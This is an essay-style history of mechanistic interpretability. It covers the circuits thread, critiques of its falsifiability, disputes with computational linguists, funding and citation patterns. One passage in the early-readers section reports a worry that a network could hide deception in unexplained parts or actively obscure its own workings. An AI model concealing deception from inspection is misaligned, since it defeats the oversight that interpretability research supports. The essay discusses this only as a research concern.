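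Instead of those tests, Olah and colleagues offered falsifiable predictions about edits to a circuit's weights. They thought that for a small enough circuit, such predictions become questions of mathematical reasoning, and they hoped that circuits could be an "epistemic foundation" for claims about whole models. The group followed through on the predictions for curves, writing working detectors by hand, but hardly at all for dog heads.

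### The journal and the invitation

Distill specialized in explanations and interactive articles that other journals seldom treated as real publications. Its volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, improving the diagrams and the writing (Distill, 2021). This emphasis on presentation suited the circuits work, because a reader who sees a grid of positive weights in the shape of a curve, next to a picture of the curve that the neuron responds to, hardly needs the text. However, readers can easily overrate such figures, because the researchers chose which grids to show.

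Independent review did little to correct for this. The thread's authors chose its articles, and their list includes none of the critical commentaries that Distill had invited. Some people had already criticized Distill for publishing too many articles by its own editors. Olah and Nick Cammarata, who both worked on *Zoom In*, helped draft the journal's reply. In it, Distill defended these articles as valuable work with many happy readers, but conceded that a journal was a poor structure for publishing them.

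Neuroscientists informally told the group about weaknesses in its methods, and one of them, Brian Wandell, pressed it in 2019 to pay attention to families of neurons. Olah presented the ideas that year in a keynote at a visualization workshop, and informally at several research institutes. The essay also invited readers to join the project through an open chat channel. Newcomers could ask there for small tasks, so a reader who liked the argument could start work at once without a position at OpenAI.

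### The first readers

An early summary on a forum for AI safety researchers praised the essay's specific, testable claims as something "upon which you might actually be able to build a field". The writer reasoned that once researchers have established that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, finding a new circuit becomes a legitimate scientific result. This would give researchers a supply of problems that everyone agrees are worth solving, which is much of what a paradigm provides in Kuhn's terms. But the argument depends on the claims being true, and the essay supported them with only a few examples.

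The comments below the summary were more sceptical. One reader brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to simple rules. Anyone can work out what a single square will do next, but there is no obvious way to know its state after a million steps without running the simulation. Similarly, understanding every small part of a network might not explain the whole. Others replied that a trained network reflects the regular structure of the world it learned from, and that even the Game of Life has stable patterns that make prediction easier. These replies make it plausible that there is structure to find, but they don't show that explanations of small parts will add up to an explanation of a whole model. The later language-model circuits haven't settled this either, because each covers one kind of sentence or one prompt.

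A second worry was that researchers might explain 95% of a network and miss something dangerous, such as deception, in the rest. One person replied that this seemed unlikely unless the network was actively obscuring its own workings, but acknowledged that they were hypothesizing.

Another commenter, who had not yet read the essay, thought the success of residual networks counted against its claims. Each layer of such a network adds a correction to the existing data instead of replacing it. With enough layers, this looks more like continuous "massaging" of the data than a series of steps a person could follow. The essay partly answers this objection by showing curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in a residual network, and Elhage and colleagues turned the same design into an advantage in transformers. The objection still has some merit, because the chain of seven Copenhagen features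 that Anthropic's researchers found looks somewhat like gradual massaging.

### Were the claims falsifiable?

Leavitt and Morcos made the most direct early criticism in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, released on 22 October 2020. They argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition based on striking individual examples and descriptions of single neurons, and that this had led to illusory progress in some cases. They warned about the appeal of visualizations, the selective choice of examples and the lack of measurement, and they counted the essay by Olah and colleagues among the work that depended on visual or qualitative claims.

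Both groups wanted falsifiable claims, so they disagreed mainly about whether the circuits work had provided any. The criticism is fair to the essay, which presents its evidence in pictures and gives hardly any numbers, but less fair to the research as a whole. *Curve Detectors* had already measured how neurons responded to drawn curves, and *Curve Circuits*, which included neurons with weights set by hand, came out three months after the criticism.

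*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set and concludes that causal and mechanistic research meets it better than other interpretability work, but that its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A strong claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. The curve neurons do well on all three. Sparse autoencoder features are weaker on the first because they change between training runs. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models was made in 2022 without any interventions on those models.

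Early enthusiasm did not lead to much academic work. In late 2021 a researcher in medical imaging wrote that the circuits papers were the first they had seen to attempt a mechanistic explanation, and was surprised that universities had done so little to follow them up, given that the code was public. The researcher guessed that tracing circuits was too slow and difficult, and that explanations built on pictures, without impressive mathematics, looked unrigorous. The researcher had also suspected that much of what the visualizations showed came from the constraints used to produce them, which the articles did not specify. An email exchange with Olah allayed that suspicion.

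The same researcher proposed a randomized trial in which one group would get the interpretability tools, another would not, and both would predict how the network responds to new images. The user studies of feature visualization resemble this, but they tested predictions about single units rather than the network's answers.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The approach spread much further after it moved to language models, and the name spread with it. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who first used it publicly in the circuits thread. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, when they compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. By 2024 the term had four meanings:

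| Meaning | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by the community that formed around the circuits papers |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

A computational linguist might train a probe to find parts of speech in a model's activations. This work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it examines activations, but not in the narrow technical sense, because the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on the linguist's background. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether their lead authors entered the field through the AI safety community or through computational linguistics.

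Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. An account of induction heads alone would not qualify. It would also have to explain how the model recognizes that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern, and how attending to an earlier token leads to its prediction.

The name "mechanistic interpretability" has largely lost its original purpose of distinguishing research on circuits from saliency methods. Researchers who call their work mechanistic now routinely use gradients, the basis of most saliency maps, to score attention heads and the connections between them.

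### Work that came before

When the circuits group turned to language models in 2021, a research community was already studying them. Its main workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular workshops at computational linguistics conferences. The field's leading conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

This community had already studied attention heads closely, especially in Google's language model BERT. In 2019, Clark and colleagues and Htut and colleagues found correlations between attention and grammatical structure, and Voita and colleagues found causal evidence for a connection. Kovaleva and colleagues described heads with predictable individual patterns. Researchers had also already used activation patching, which means swapping in activations from another input. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues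 were the first to apply it to neural networks, both in 2020. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from the same year.

Related work goes back to the 1990s, when researchers extracted simple step-by-step machines from small recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues compare this to today's search for circuits. Their history also includes research from 2014 that found edge detectors in the early layers of AlexNet and more complex patterns deeper in the network. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues found individual neurons in a language model that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Olah and colleagues wrote that others had already suggested ideas like their first and third claims, about features and universality, which leaves the claim about circuits as the newest of the three.

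The induction head papers joined an existing line of research, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with an advance. They say earlier studies had described heads one at a time, while these papers explained how pairs of heads work together. They report that the result excited computational linguists too.

Relations worsened when the newer community began publishing at academic conferences. On social media, established researchers complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering their results. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who helped found BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant research.

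These complaints date from 2023 and 2024 and concern later papers. Belinkov, for example, was writing about a method for controlling language models through their internal representations. The complaints are good evidence that newcomers didn't know the literature, but weak evidence that the 2021 and 2022 results were old. The account also comes largely from one side, since Saphra had published on interpreting language models before the circuits group began studying them. Saphra is also one of the many co-authors of the survey by Barez and colleagues, so the two histories are not fully independent.

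### How the approach spread

Distill announced its hiatus on 2 July 2021. Its editors were burnt out, partly because they had to mentor authors and then decide whether to reject their work. They had also stopped believing in the journal's original purpose, because publication in a journal didn't make institutions that disliked unusual formats take an article more seriously. They expected authors to publish most such work on their own websites.

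Anthropic's interpretability team did this in December, so the successor to the circuits thread, unlike the original, belonged to a company. Distill's editors had warned in their announcement that an article on an organization's own site can look like that organization's property, which may make outsiders less comfortable about collaborating.

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. As a result, many computational linguists didn't know that the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and its members could take the linguists' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

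New researchers also learned about the field mainly from people close to the papers. Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, has been a major entry point for people from outside machine learning. Nanda, a core contributor to the 2022 induction head paper, wrote the guide that many beginners used. He and Joseph Bloom also released TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models. In his guide, Nanda avoided strictly defining mechanistic interpretability and wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. In many popular guides, the earliest readings on language models date from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one and never come across the BERT studies.

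Money also helped. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities connected to effective altruism, a movement to do good as efficiently as possible, have given millions in grants for this research. They name Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the funders but give no total, so it is hard to say how much the grants mattered. They also describe other incentives: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and established researchers began to use the label partly to show that they were part of the conversation.

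The communities have since moved closer. BlackboxNLP held a panel discussion on the divide in 2023, and a large machine learning conference hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was written by researchers from AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and MATS. Nanda is one of them, and so is Atticus Geiger, whose causal experiments came before the induction head papers.

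### Counting papers

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka tried to measure the field's growth by searching databases of academic publications in spring 2025. Their figures from one of these, Web of Science, are:

| Search phrase | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |

By this count, publications on mechanistic interpretability grew almost eightfold in two years, while those on explainable AI roughly doubled. Mechanistic interpretability still had only about 1% as many papers as explainable AI. The exact numbers are doubtful, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also report that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025 returned 24 papers in total, fewer than the 35 in the table. They point out that the database leaves out blogs and forums, where much of the research appeared.

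They attribute the growth since 2020 to the term's introduction. This is true almost by definition, since they counted papers that contain the term. If researchers who already studied the insides of language models began to call their work mechanistic, some of the growth must also come from relabelling. The figures show that the name caught on, but not how many researchers built on the circuits thread or the induction head papers.

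Accounts of the field's origins differ too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones, including the 2020 essay, two studies of causal interventions in language models from the same year, and the 2021 paper on two-layer transformers. They omit the 2022 paper on induction heads, which Barez and colleagues discuss at length.

### What a citation does

Counting citations would be more direct than counting phrases, but it would combine papers that rely on a result with papers that only mention it. A few recent papers show how much these two uses can differ.

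In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 test for induction heads is an instrument. The researchers fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then looked for the components that mattered most for each task. They scored the connection from component u to component v by

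score(u → v) = |average of ∇L · (a − a′)|,

where a is v's activation on a normal prompt, a′ is its activation when u receives a prompt with the key information masked, and ∇L is the gradient of the performance measure with respect to v's activation. They kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and listed the attention heads involved. They then used TransformerLens to find each model's induction heads on repeated random tokens, and calculated the overlap as the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either.

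The overlap was highest, at 16.66%, for GPT-2 small on a set of questions about short passages, but this is about what chance would produce. Of the model's 144 heads, 24 were induction heads and 109 were important, and 19 were both, since 19 / (24 + 109 − 19) is 16.7%. A random selection of 109 heads would include about 24 × 109 / 144, or 18, of the induction heads. On one sentiment task, only 2 of the 24 induction heads were among the 80 important heads, compared with about 13 by chance. Li and colleagues suggest that question answering may reuse induction heads because the answer has to come from the text. However, the figures are better evidence that sentiment classification makes little use of induction heads than that question answering depends on them.

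The 2022 test clearly helped the researchers by giving them a definite set of heads, and the comparison could have come out either way. They could use the test without accepting that induction heads account for most in-context learning. So could Yin and Steinhardt, who used induction scores to argue against part of the 2022 thesis.

Other papers cite the 2020 essay less critically. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that "the fundamental unit of neural network representations is a feature" as part of the field's basic vocabulary, although nearly the same sentence was the first of three speculative claims in the essay. They still call universality, another of the three, a hypothesis, but they drop this caution for features, even though the evidence that features are *fundamental* remains weak. A recent philosophical paper on explanation cites the essay, along with four other works, to support the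 statement that understanding networks can help with AI safety, ethics and cognitive science. The essay contains no experiment on any of these, so the citation does little more than acknowledge a well-known predecessor.

These examples show why a high citation count would be poor evidence that later researchers had checked the original results, but there are too few of them to tell which kind of citation is more common.

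### Earned and social reasons

The case that the papers deserved their influence is strongest for induction heads. The random-token test needs no special dataset, works on any transformer whose attention patterns are available, and produces a clear result within minutes on a small model. Researchers outside Anthropic found the heads in other models almost immediately. Computational linguists, who had no social reason to welcome the newcomers, also found the result interesting. A small mechanism that anyone can find and debate is a good starting point for a field, even if the largest claim about it turns out to be wrong.

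But the quality of the evidence can't fully explain the papers' influence, because the best-supported result did not spread the most. The curve circuit has the more thorough case, with seven kinds of argument and a working reconstruction, but it had attracted little academic follow-up by late 2021. For induction heads, the team itself rated the evidence about large models as only medium and correlational. Much of the difference probably comes from the subject. After GPT-3, researchers, funders and people worried about AI turned to language models, and an explanation of curve detection was less useful to them.

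Social influence shows most clearly in what researchers chose to study next. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes the focus of the whole community. They list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone to the company's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders, although computational linguists had been interested in sparse representations for years. The follow-ups were real research, and some exposed faults in the method, but a large share of the field's effort had followed one company's choice of topic, and the methods the company passed over received less scrutiny.

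Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the AI safety community lost faith in this research, some people and money would leave and others would carry on. Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in December 2025. In September 2026, Li and colleagues, mainly from the University of Liverpool, published a paper with support from a British research council. Their stated purpose was to understand fine-tuning, and they still used the induction test from 2022.
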